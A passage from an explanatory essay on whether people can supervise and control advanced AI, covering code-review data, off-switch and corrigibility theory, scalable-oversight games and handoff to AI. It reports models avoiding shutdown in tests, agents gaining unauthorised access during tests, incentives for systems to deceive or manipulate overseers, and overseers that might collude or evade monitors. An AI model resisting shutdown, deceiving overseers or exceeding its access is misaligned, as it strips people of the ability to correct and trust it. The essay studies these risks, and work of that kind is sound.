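The most detailed measurements come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI. To account for general trends, they also tracked colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

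By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. He and his colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI, and even that estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much. The company also had many recent projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so they regard the gain as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. In code from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

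Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by having people review less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much volume the company would have lost by maintaining its earlier level of supervision. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests and reviewers had kept the same pace, volume could have risen only about 1.7-fold, and the company would have given up nearly half the volume it reached. This probably overstates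 the loss, because the company could have moved more staff into reviewing. In practice, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. On this evidence, the company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. However, developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They also counted pull requests without measuring the value of the changes.

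### Supervision in name only

Throughout the study, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. The records don't show whether a reviewer spent ten minutes reading carefully before one of these approvals or didn't read the change at all. A regulator who asked whether a person had approved the change couldn't tell either.

There are good reasons to suspect that people check less carefully when volume is high. They tend to accept a machine's recommendation with too little scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. In a field experiment with consultants that Catalini and colleagues cite, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others found that people trusted AI on tasks it handled badly, because they couldn't tell those tasks from the ones it did well. Greater reliability may make people less attentive. A checker who makes 80 six-minute checks a day, with one fault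 per thousand items, will meet a fault about every two and a half working weeks. She would need unusual discipline to read the 900th item as carefully as the first. A theoretical model by Susan Athey and others implies that an organisation can sometimes do better with a less reliable system, because its staff stay alert.

The software study only partly supports this worry. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones and took about 20% longer to accept them after the first review, so they were evidently not approving everything without scrutiny.

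Even an alert supervisor can lack real control over a system that acts too fast. If a system rebalances a power grid every few milliseconds, an operator can review what it did but can't approve anything before it happens. In their general survey, *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that control is meaningful only if people understand the decision, can intervene in time and see their intervention take effect. By that standard, an official who signs a thousand permits a day has little control over any of them.

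The law may still treat her as being in charge. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act is based on the assumption that a product's risks stay fairly stable and its effects pass through human users. They think its oversight duties suit autonomous agents poorly. An agent's behaviour may depend on one company's model, another's software and a third's instructions, so responsibility is divided, and regulators who check only occasionally lack the tools to intervene. Liu and Xu similarly argue that once people give up control in practice, it becomes unclear who should answer for the harm. A signature could make matters worse by placing the blame on someone who had no realistic chance of finding the fault. The region would then have paid for her time without gaining safety or accountability.

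### Checking results instead of steps

Supervision would take much less time if people stopped trying to approve every step, because approval time rises with output, while the time needed to set goals and check results is largely fixed. Suppose the region in the energy example requires officials to approve 10,000 design changes at six minutes each. That takes 1,000 hours, and a programme a hundred times as large takes 100,000. If officials instead spend 1,000 hours setting goals and limits and then inspecting results, the larger programme may need few extra hours, since it takes no longer to write "keep bills where they are" for a hundred power stations than for one.

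Inspecting results can also take little time. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one item in a thousand is faulty. At six minutes each, this takes 300 hours, whether the system produced 30,000 items or 30 million. The 95% figure holds only if checkers recognise the faults they see and the system doesn't behave differently on the items they check.

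Reviewing results can also catch failures that are not visible in any single step. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic told its Claude model to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Someone approving each sale might well have allowed the discounts, but the month-end accounts showed a loss.

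People could keep the final say on the most dangerous steps. Liu and Xu would let AI handle routine work such as data entry alone, require human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and leave high-risk decisions such as those in robotic surgery to people. Suppose 90% of output needs no check, 9% needs the usual six minutes of human attention per hour's worth of output, and 1% needs a full hour. The average is then 0.019 hours of attention per hour's worth of output, and the cap on output rises from 10 to about 53. The riskiest 1% takes up more than half of the checking time. If 5% of output were high-risk, with the 9% unchanged, the cap would fall to 17, so how much supervision slows growth depends heavily on how much work people consider too dangerous to delegate.

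Catalini and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people state what they want, machines do the work, and people check the outcome and take responsibility for it. They also recommend that systems fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can check.

This makes a low cost plausible, but only where mistakes do little harm before people discover them. The vending machine lost a little money. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with improved models and a second AI agent as chief executive. That system did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. These losses were small, but an unreliable system running a reactor could do serious harm before anyone discovered the problem. Sampling doesn't help with very rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one item in a billion is catastrophic,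 people would have to check three billion items, which at six minutes each would occupy about 170,000 people for a year. They would need some other reason to trust the system, and whether anyone can supply one is a separate question.

Setting goals also takes time, and people need to set more of them when growth is fast. Although a hundred copies of a familiar power station can share one set of limits, fast growth depends on a steady supply of new technologies, which raise new questions about what people want and what they will put up with. If a century of inventions arrived in a decade, legislators would have a tenth of the usual time to decide about each one.

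## Can anyone guarantee that a superintelligent system stays under control?

Nobody can guarantee this today. Developers would have to specify what people want, get a system to pursue it, and prove that it does. Each task can fail even if the others succeed. In the energy example, officials might forget the fish in the river when they write the goal. Even with a perfect goal, training might produce a system that pursues something slightly different. And supervisors might not be able to tell a system that had learned exactly the right goal from one that hadn't. Most of what researchers know about these tasks comes from theorems about simplified models, and the experiments all involve systems far short of superintelligence.

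### Machines that are unsure what people want

Developers usually give an AI system a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that this approach becomes untenable as systems grow more capable, because people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly. He argues that a capable machine would pursue the flawed objective and might act early to stop anyone from interfering.

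In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that developers follow three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Behaviour here includes commands, permissions and inaction. Officials would no longer have to remember to mention the fish, because the system would treat their written goal as evidence of what they want rather than a complete statement of it. The mathematical version is called an assistance game. In the simplest case, a person knows how much she values each outcome, and the machine has to maximise that value without knowing what it is.

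Learning preferences from behaviour is hard, though, because people make mistakes. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a system could satisfy people by gradually shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell considers both to be open problems.

### The off-switch game

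*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to work out when a machine would let people switch it off. The machine has a plan. It can bypass the people in charge and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, letting people approve it or press the switch.

Suppose the region's system plans to flood a valley for a reservoir. It is 90% confident that the residents would welcome this, in which case the plan is worth 10 to them. If they wouldn't, the plan is worth −40. Switching off is worth 0. The system expects

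- 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 if it floods the valley at once
- 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 if it waits and people always decide correctly

Waiting is better by 4, which is exactly the expected harm that people would prevent (0.1 × 40). So the system gains by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly sure that nobody will need it. In general, its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

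where U is the value of the plan to people, E is the average over what the system believes U might be, and π(U) is the probability that people let the plan go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is positive whenever people decide rationally and the system thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

If the system is certain that the plan is worth 10, it expects 10 whether it waits or not, so it has no incentive to wait. Even a small chance of human error then makes bypassing people the better option. The table shows what happens in the valley example if people make the wrong decision at a fixed rate.

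| System's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if people never err | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 99.9% confidence, the system would no longer wait for somebody who makes a mistake once in 200 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, but they find the same trade-off. They also point out that ignoring people is sometimes right; for example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

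This is a problem for control because a system that keeps learning about people should become more confident over time. If its confidence is justified, losing the ability to switch it off may do little harm. But it could also be confident and wrong, since its uncertainty covers only the possibilities its designers thought of. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

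The result also depends on people's decisions being the system's only source of information. If it could learn the residents' views another way, it might disable the switch, find out what they want and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as serious. It seems especially serious for a superintelligent system, which could learn a lot about the residents without asking them.

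Designers could make a system less certain than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss of usefulness is larger when the system has more options, and a system in charge of a whole economy would have a great many.

### Why a system might resist correction

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible system as one that accepts correction from its programmers, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and makes sure that people can correct any new systems it builds. But they argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction. For example, a system that aims to double the energy supply will probably produce less energy if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to resist both even without a survival instinct. Knowing that its programmers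 meant to give it a different goal wouldn't remove that reason, because it would judge the correction by the goal it already has.

They study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and set five conditions. The system should

1. shut down when somebody presses the button
2. have no incentive to prevent the press
3. have no incentive to cause the press
4. build only successors that also obey shutdown commands
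5. otherwise pursue its normal goal

An obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down once somebody has pressed the button. Suppose that finishing the energy project is worth 100 to the system, shutting down on command is worth c, and officials are 50% likely to press. At a cost of 5 to the project, the system could mislead them and lower that probability to 10%. This pays if

0.9 × 95 + 0.1c > 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c

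which is true whenever c is below about 89. At the same cost, the system could behave alarmingly enough to raise the probability to 90%, and this pays whenever c is above about 101. Between those values it has no reason to do either. But if manipulation costs the project only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to a quarter of a point around 100. A superintelligent system would presumably find manipulation cheap, so its designers would have to set the reward almost exactly right. Even then the system would merely be indifferent to the button, with no reason to repair it.

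Penalties for deception have a similar weakness. The system would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would have reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a system that never has an incentive to deceive, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all five conditions.

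### Newer designs and their price

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five conditions across a broad class of situations, including ones where the machine can tamper with its own reward. Nayebi replaces the single reward with five ranked goals: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. He sets the weights so that no amount of energy could justify a lie. For a single decision, he proves that such a system waits for people and leaves the switch alone. If the system has learned the five goals only approximately, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the error.

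This is progress on a problem that had been open for ten years, but the guarantee is narrow. The system puts waiting for approval first, so it asks before every action. This gives people control over means, with all the demands on their time described earlier. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system isn't necessarily beneficial, since people may approve a bad plan.

His guarantee for a series of decisions is much weaker. His conditions can hold only if the system values a benefit one round from now at less than a ninth of the same benefit today. Under those conditions, the upper limit on the probability of failure grows at least ninefold with each round. A limit of one in a million for one round would pass 100% by the eighth, at which point it no longer guarantees anything. The theorem does not come close to covering a system that plans power stations decades ahead.

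Other researchers try to change which futures the system compares. In a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, a system has preferences only between futures of the same length, so it doesn't mind whether it runs for two years or ten. Carissa Cullen and others have trained small agents in this way to collect coins on a grid. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents give up too much. In one example, pressing a button gives the agent three extra moves, enough to collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses it, while one trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also criticises the performance penalty, and offers a way to modify a goal to meet four of the five conditions, with an extension for corrigible successors.

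### How strong is the case that systems will resist?

Thorstad also doubts that systems would resist shutdown when it matters most. Self-preservation may help with many goals, but a system can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals that have nothing to do with human welfare, and a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong.

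Thorstad is also sceptical of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which implies that systems are likely to avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that training gives no information about how a system values situations it has never met. Thorstad replies that present-day AI systems do generalise. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one. Similarly, training that rewards deference might produce lasting corrigibility, a possibility that *The Veto Variable* attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. This approach would fail if the training didn't carry over to new situations.

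The most comprehensive test Thorstad found is by Jeremy Schlatter and others, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down.

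This looks more like confusion about instructions than a determination to survive, and nothing in the test was dangerous. But shutdown is only one part of control. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests.

Thorstad's criticisms weaken the claim that superintelligent systems will resist correction by default, but finding gaps in the argument for that claim doesn't guarantee that a system will obey. Even a 2% rate of resistance would be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

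### Can weaker judges supervise stronger systems?

If people can't be sure what a system is trying to do, they could judge its work instead. Scalable oversight is meant to let them do this even when the work is too difficult for them to check unaided. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. An official who couldn't design a reactor casing might still follow a dispute about one weld. If the argument for the design has a thousand steps, the opposing system needs to identify only one false step, and the official has to check only that one.

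This works if the flaw can be found. A dishonest debater could present an argument so tangled that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't say where. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jonah Brown-Cohen and others have proved guarantees for some forms of debate and found conditions under which one version still works against such obfuscated arguments. These results apply to idealised debaters and judges, so experiments are needed too.

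Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. They measured general ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven. From the results they fitted curves and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points stronger:

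| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden adversary in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens, approaching 50% in Debate. Nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligent system from its human supervisors, but 400 is probably an underestimate.

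These estimates already include some help from intermediate systems. Engels and colleagues assume that a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They use the number of steps that gives the best odds. More steps narrow the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. This approach also leaves people depending on AI overseers.

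Some of the results were encouraging. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Mafia, the ability to detect deception improved faster than the ability to deceive. Better models succeeded more often at planting hidden behaviour in code, but mainly because more of their code worked, not because they hid it better. If designers could find forms of oversight in which the overseer gains more from extra ability than the opponent does, a chain of overseers might work well.

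The games are also simplified. Researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a simulated escape differs from a real one. The debaters were supposed to oppose each other, while real systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for superintelligence, but they do show that oversight can fail often even when the systems are fairly close in capability.

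Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to pass such a test repeatedly. If each new generation of systems has a probability p of permanently escaping control, the chance of still being in control halves every

log(1/2)/log(1 − p)

generations. With p at 10% this is about six and a half generations, and with p at 1% it is about 69. Rapid progress would bring each generation sooner, so the same p would use up the time faster.

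### What mathematics rules out

A mathematical proof of control would be a better guarantee than a good record in games. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no such proof is possible for superintelligence, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm people.

The argument builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect test for harm existed. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful if and only if P stops. Testing the new program for harm would therefore reveal whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a perfect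 harm test can't exist.

Even small programs can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a theoretical computer with only five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. One with six states runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, far too many for anyone to watch it finish.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a test that has to work for every possible program. Developers need to prove something about only one program, and they can choose which one to build. For example, a developer can prove that a program that only adds two numbers will stop, even though the halting problem has no general solution. Undecidability also doesn't rule out a test that approves a system only when it finds a proof that the system is safe. Such a test would never approve a harmful system, though it would reject many harmless ones.

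Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They deny that this would help with superintelligence, because a system that can tackle epidemics or climate change has to be able to run any program and respond to the state of the whole world. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a general-purpose system could still send its commands through a small program that blocks certain actions, and engineers might prove that the small program always works. They could prove, for example, that no command from the system will open a particular dam gate without two officials' keys. But the proof wouldn't cover a system that persuaded both officials to turn their keys.

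Nayebi makes a similar distinction. He proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system, once somebody has tampered with it, will ever violate corrigibility. But he argues that auditors can check efficiently for violations within a limited number of steps. He has in mind the length of present-day safety tests, or thousands of tokens (roughly, words or parts of words). An energy system would run for decades and could misbehave after behaving well throughout the test.

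Any proof also needs an exact statement of what the system must not do. "Keep the gate closed" is easy to express in mathematics, but "do not harm anyone" is not, so a proof does not avoid the difficulty of specifying what people want. A proof about software would also not cover a hardware failure or a wrong assumption about how the river behaves.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Other dangerous industries operate without absolute guarantees of safety. Developers can instead make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft, and less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage for nuclear reactors. No one has shown that oversight of a much stronger AI system can be anywhere near that reliable.

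A safety case for the region's energy system might combine a proof about the dam gates, an off switch, debates over new designs and a backup grid that people can run themselves. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and independently, all three will fail together once in a million times. Reactor engineers can often justify assuming something close to independence by separating the equipment. That assumption is harder to justify for a superintelligent system, which might defeat all three safeguards on purpose. If it could do that even once in a thousand times, the combined failure rate would be about a thousand times the calculated rate, however reliable each safeguard had looked in its own tests.

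## Could the controllers themselves be artificial?

People may be too slow to check a superintelligent system's work and not clever enough to judge it. An emulated mind or another AI system could supervise the system on their behalf, or hold the final authority itself. Either could probably keep pace with the system, but it is less certain whose preferences it would serve, or whether people could remove it if they disliked the results.

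### Emulated people

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, based on a detailed scan and accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody yet knows how to make one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what an economy run by emulations might look like, and assumes that a typical emulation would think roughly 1,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, an emulated official would finish a six-minute check in about a third of a second and a week-long review in about ten minutes.

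The region in the energy example could also copy her. Human supervision caps output when checkers run out of hours, but the region could add emulated checkers as the work grows. Suppose checking takes a tenth as long as producing, and an emulation needs the same hardware as a machine worker. The region then needs one checker for every ten workers, and supervision takes up about 9% of the hardware. If an emulation needs ten times as much hardware, supervision takes up half. That is a large share of the economy, but it is fixed, so it would not stop growth.

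But running faster wouldn't make the official cleverer. She could read every page of a reactor design and still not follow the physics. Her speed would also create a gap between her and the people she works for. If a minister gave her instructions at nine in the morning and came back at five, she would have had eleven months to think about them.

Emulations are attractive as controllers because nobody has to write down human values for them. But each emulation has one person's values, not the region's. Hanson expects employers to copy mainly the most productive people, so most emulations might descend from a few hundred originals. Copying could also create new loyalties. Carl Shulman argues in a 2010 paper on emulations and "superorganisms" that competition would favour groups of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group can make a thousand copies for an afternoon's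 work and delete them in the evening, and the copies can trust one another because they want the same things. Shulman thinks these groups could help to solve global coordination problems, but could also override human values. Using many copies of an honest inspector would make bribery difficult, but if they all reached the same wrong conclusion, they would be hard to overrule.

Anyone with access to the hardware could dismiss an emulation by pausing the program, but deleting a mind that remembers a childhood and wants to go on living looks much like killing someone. Saving her and restarting her later would be less drastic. Officials would also have to act without warning, because a month's notice would give her about 80 subjective years to prepare.

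### Who checks the checker?

An AI overseer supervises other systems on people's behalf. Researchers study such arrangements, including debates between models and chains of models, as "scalable oversight". The overseer can work as fast as the systems it supervises, and it is supposed to serve whatever preferences its owners gave it. The owners can replace it if they can tell when it is failing.

That proviso leads to a regress. If people can't judge the energy system's work, they probably can't tell whether the overseer is judging it properly either. They could appoint a second overseer to watch the first and a third to watch the second, but the last one would still be supervised by people who can't fully check it, or by nobody.

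People could test the last overseer on faults they do understand. Engineers might hide 100 known faults among the region's designs and count how many the overseer reports. If it reports 90, they can be 95% confident that it catches between about 83% and 94% of faults of that kind. But the engineers can only plant faults they have thought of, and a deceptive overseer might recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

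Overseers could also watch one another. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) wants many companies' systems to check each other so that people stay in control, and he regards concentration of power as the greatest risk. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. Human institutions deal with the regress in much the same way, since courts, newspapers and auditors check each other and none is the final checker.

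As with the three safeguards in a safety case, how much this helps depends on whether the overseers fail independently. Three checkers that each miss 10% of faults together miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same faults. In between, suppose some share q of faults is invisible to every checker and the rest are missed independently, with each checker still missing 10% overall. The combined miss rate for n checkers is

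q + (1 − q) × pⁿ, where p = (0.1 − q)/(1 − q)

| Faults that no checker can see (q) | Missed by three checkers | Missed by ten checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | one in ten billion |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A shared blind spot of 1% makes three checkers about ten times worse than the independent calculation suggests, and adding seven more barely helps. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured q for overseers of a superintelligent system. It is probably above zero, because copies of one model share all its blind spots, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. They may also face the same political pressure. In a remark in *AI #191*, Hanson warns that powerful parties may press AI firms to slant any system put in charge of something important. Buying overseers from three firms won't help if one government presses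 all three.

Overseers could also notice a fault and agree not to report it. Independent training doesn't rule this out, because separately trained systems might still discover a common interest.

Adding checkers also produces more false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 designs are faulty, and each of three independent checkers wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. If any one checker can block a design, together they block about 1,400 sound designs along with nearly all the faulty ones. People must then settle about 1,600 cases. At six minutes each, that takes 160 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to check every design. This raises the cap on output about sixfold, from 10 to about 63. The cap would disappear only if people let an AI settle the disagreements as well.

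### Two kinds of handoff

At that point people have made some kind of handoff to AI systems. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds that are often confused. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the important decisions, either formally or because people approve whatever the systems recommend. In a trust handoff, the systems could betray people if they chose to, and people depend on them not to.

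Both already happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI model write most of a program is trusting it not to hide a security hole that she wouldn't notice. If she also stops choosing how to organise the program and accepts each suggestion unless it is obviously absurd, she has handed over decisions too.

Kokotajlo's large-scale examples come from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast he co-wrote. In the story's September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help run their own network security while designing their successor. People still give the orders, but if Agent-4 is disloyal, they may already have lost. By July 2028, in the story's happier ending, another system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The human committee in charge doesn't object, because whenever its members objected before, the system patiently explained why they were wrong.

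Kokotajlo compares this committee to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. The comparison is useful but slightly incomplete, because the king, like the voters in the referendum, still has some control if the vizier would plan differently for a king who wanted different things.

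A trust handoff can easily happen without a decision handoff, as with Agent-4. Kokotajlo finds the reverse hard to imagine, because systems that make every important decision would have to be controlled so well that they couldn't seize power even if they tried. People may have good reason to withhold decisions from systems they trust. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or defy it, and still reject her because she takes more risks than it would.

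He and his colleagues expect powerful organisations to trust AI systems too early, while the danger is still high, and to hand over decisions too late, keeping people involved even once those people mostly get in the way. They aren't confident in this forecast, which is about politics, and the organisations might have sound reasons for keeping people involved that long.

Critics of Kokotajlo's draft say that its terms are imprecise. A company's employees could ruin it if they acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. A group of AI systems that check one another could count as a way to avoid a trust handoff or as an extreme example of one, since people would be helpless if all the systems colluded. One critic would rather ask how good the checks are and how concentrated the power is. That seems a better question for designing institutions, but his terms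 expose a common evasion, the claim that people will always make the final decisions when the systems could already overrule them. Another commenter adds an intermediate case, in which a president makes every decision himself but relies entirely on briefings written by an AI.

### What safe deference would require

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines a case in which people temporarily hand AI systems almost all the work of building better successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. Redwood considers deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but thinks it may be the best option left if time runs out.

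People would keep the decisions that depend most on values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the resources of space. The systems would also have to stay corrigible to some group of people or to an institution that people ultimately run. As for the systems themselves, Redwood's main conditions are that they

- aren't secretly pursuing power or goals of their own
- really try to do what people want on open-ended tasks that nobody can check well
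- are competent at those tasks, and have good judgement where feedback is poor or absent
- can keep their successors aligned while also dealing with rival AI projects and other threats

The second and third conditions may be harder to meet than they look. Developers can train a system to write working code because a test shows whether the code runs. No similar test shows whether a system's safety strategy was wise, at least not until it is too late to choose another. In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, the Redwood essay's author says that these two conditions might be larger obstacles in practice than power-seeking.

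Redwood hopes that the first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because they would improve their successors, a possibility it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose a system's judgement is wrong 5% of the time. If each generation cuts the error rate by a fifth, the rate falls to about 0.5% after ten generations. If each generation raises it by a fifth, the rate reaches 31%. Safety would therefore depend less on how good the first system was than on whether it made the next one better or worse. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not about how easy it is to reach. It guesses that well-prepared systems would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks if they had about a month's lead over rivals. No experiment supports that guess yet.

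It also recommends deferring to the weakest systems that can do the job, which would be roughly as capable as top human experts. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. They might still think more than 30 times as fast as people, so waiting a day for an official's answer would delay them by the equivalent of a month of human thinking. Redwood therefore expects human help to become too slow soon after the handoff. At first, people could do some of the strategic work and trust the systems with other tasks.

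However, the line between managing risks and deciding values is not very clear. Redwood suggests that the systems could gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Many voters would consider sabotaging another country the kind of decision they wanted to keep. Requiring the systems to ask first would bring back the delays of human decision-making, but letting them act without asking would hand over more control than the plan says.

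### Could people take control back?

A handoff would be less frightening if people could reverse it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls for a legal process for this, something like a constitutional convention at which people could take back control. The blogger also questions the assumption that human rule is the reversible option, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

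Handing power to AI systems is harder to reverse than keeping it, though, because people can take it back only if the systems let them or if they can force the systems to. A misaligned system would have reason to refuse, and that is when people would most need to reverse the decision. A right to take back control therefore amounts to a requirement that the systems be corrigible, which is difficult to meet.

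People would also have to be able to do the job again. An official who spends ten years reviewing an AI system's plans gets practice in judging solutions, but not in producing them or carrying them out under pressure. Her skills would fade, like those of checkers who no longer get routine work. A successful handoff makes this worse, because when everything runs well, nobody notices the loss and training human staff looks like a waste of money.

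The region could reduce the problem by running the power grid without the AI for one week a year. That would take about 2% of the year, and the occasional blackout would show what staff had forgotten. This works for a grid that people once ran themselves, but it would not work for a technology that AI systems invented and no person ever understood. The share of the economy that people could take back would therefore shrink as fast growth continued.

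### The dispute over permanent handover

Some writers would accept a handover that people never reverse. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguishes this from "successionism", the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or tramples on their interests. What he calls "handoverism" puts human interests first and holds that aligned AI systems in control might serve them well. He finds handoverism plausible. He sees the state as a provider of order, coordination and redistribution, and argues that if machines can provide these services better than politicians, people should let them, just as they would let robots collect the rubbish.

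Alexander describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", would make military AI systems loyal to democracy and not to any person or group. He proposes this because would-be tyrants need soldiers and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. Once machines replace both, whoever commands the machines could seize power. Requiring several officials to agree doesn't solve this, because they could seize power together. Alexander thinks even this version would be a handover, because the government would ultimately rest on the values of its machines.

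This is probably his best argument, because somebody or something has to be able to refuse an unlawful order. But it supports much less than permanent rule by AI. Machines that only refused to take part in coups would act as a constitutional limit and leave every other decision with elected people. The name also points to a danger. Turkey's army regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Machines that defend democracy must decide what counts as an attack on it, and if they decide wrongly, nobody has the force to stop them.

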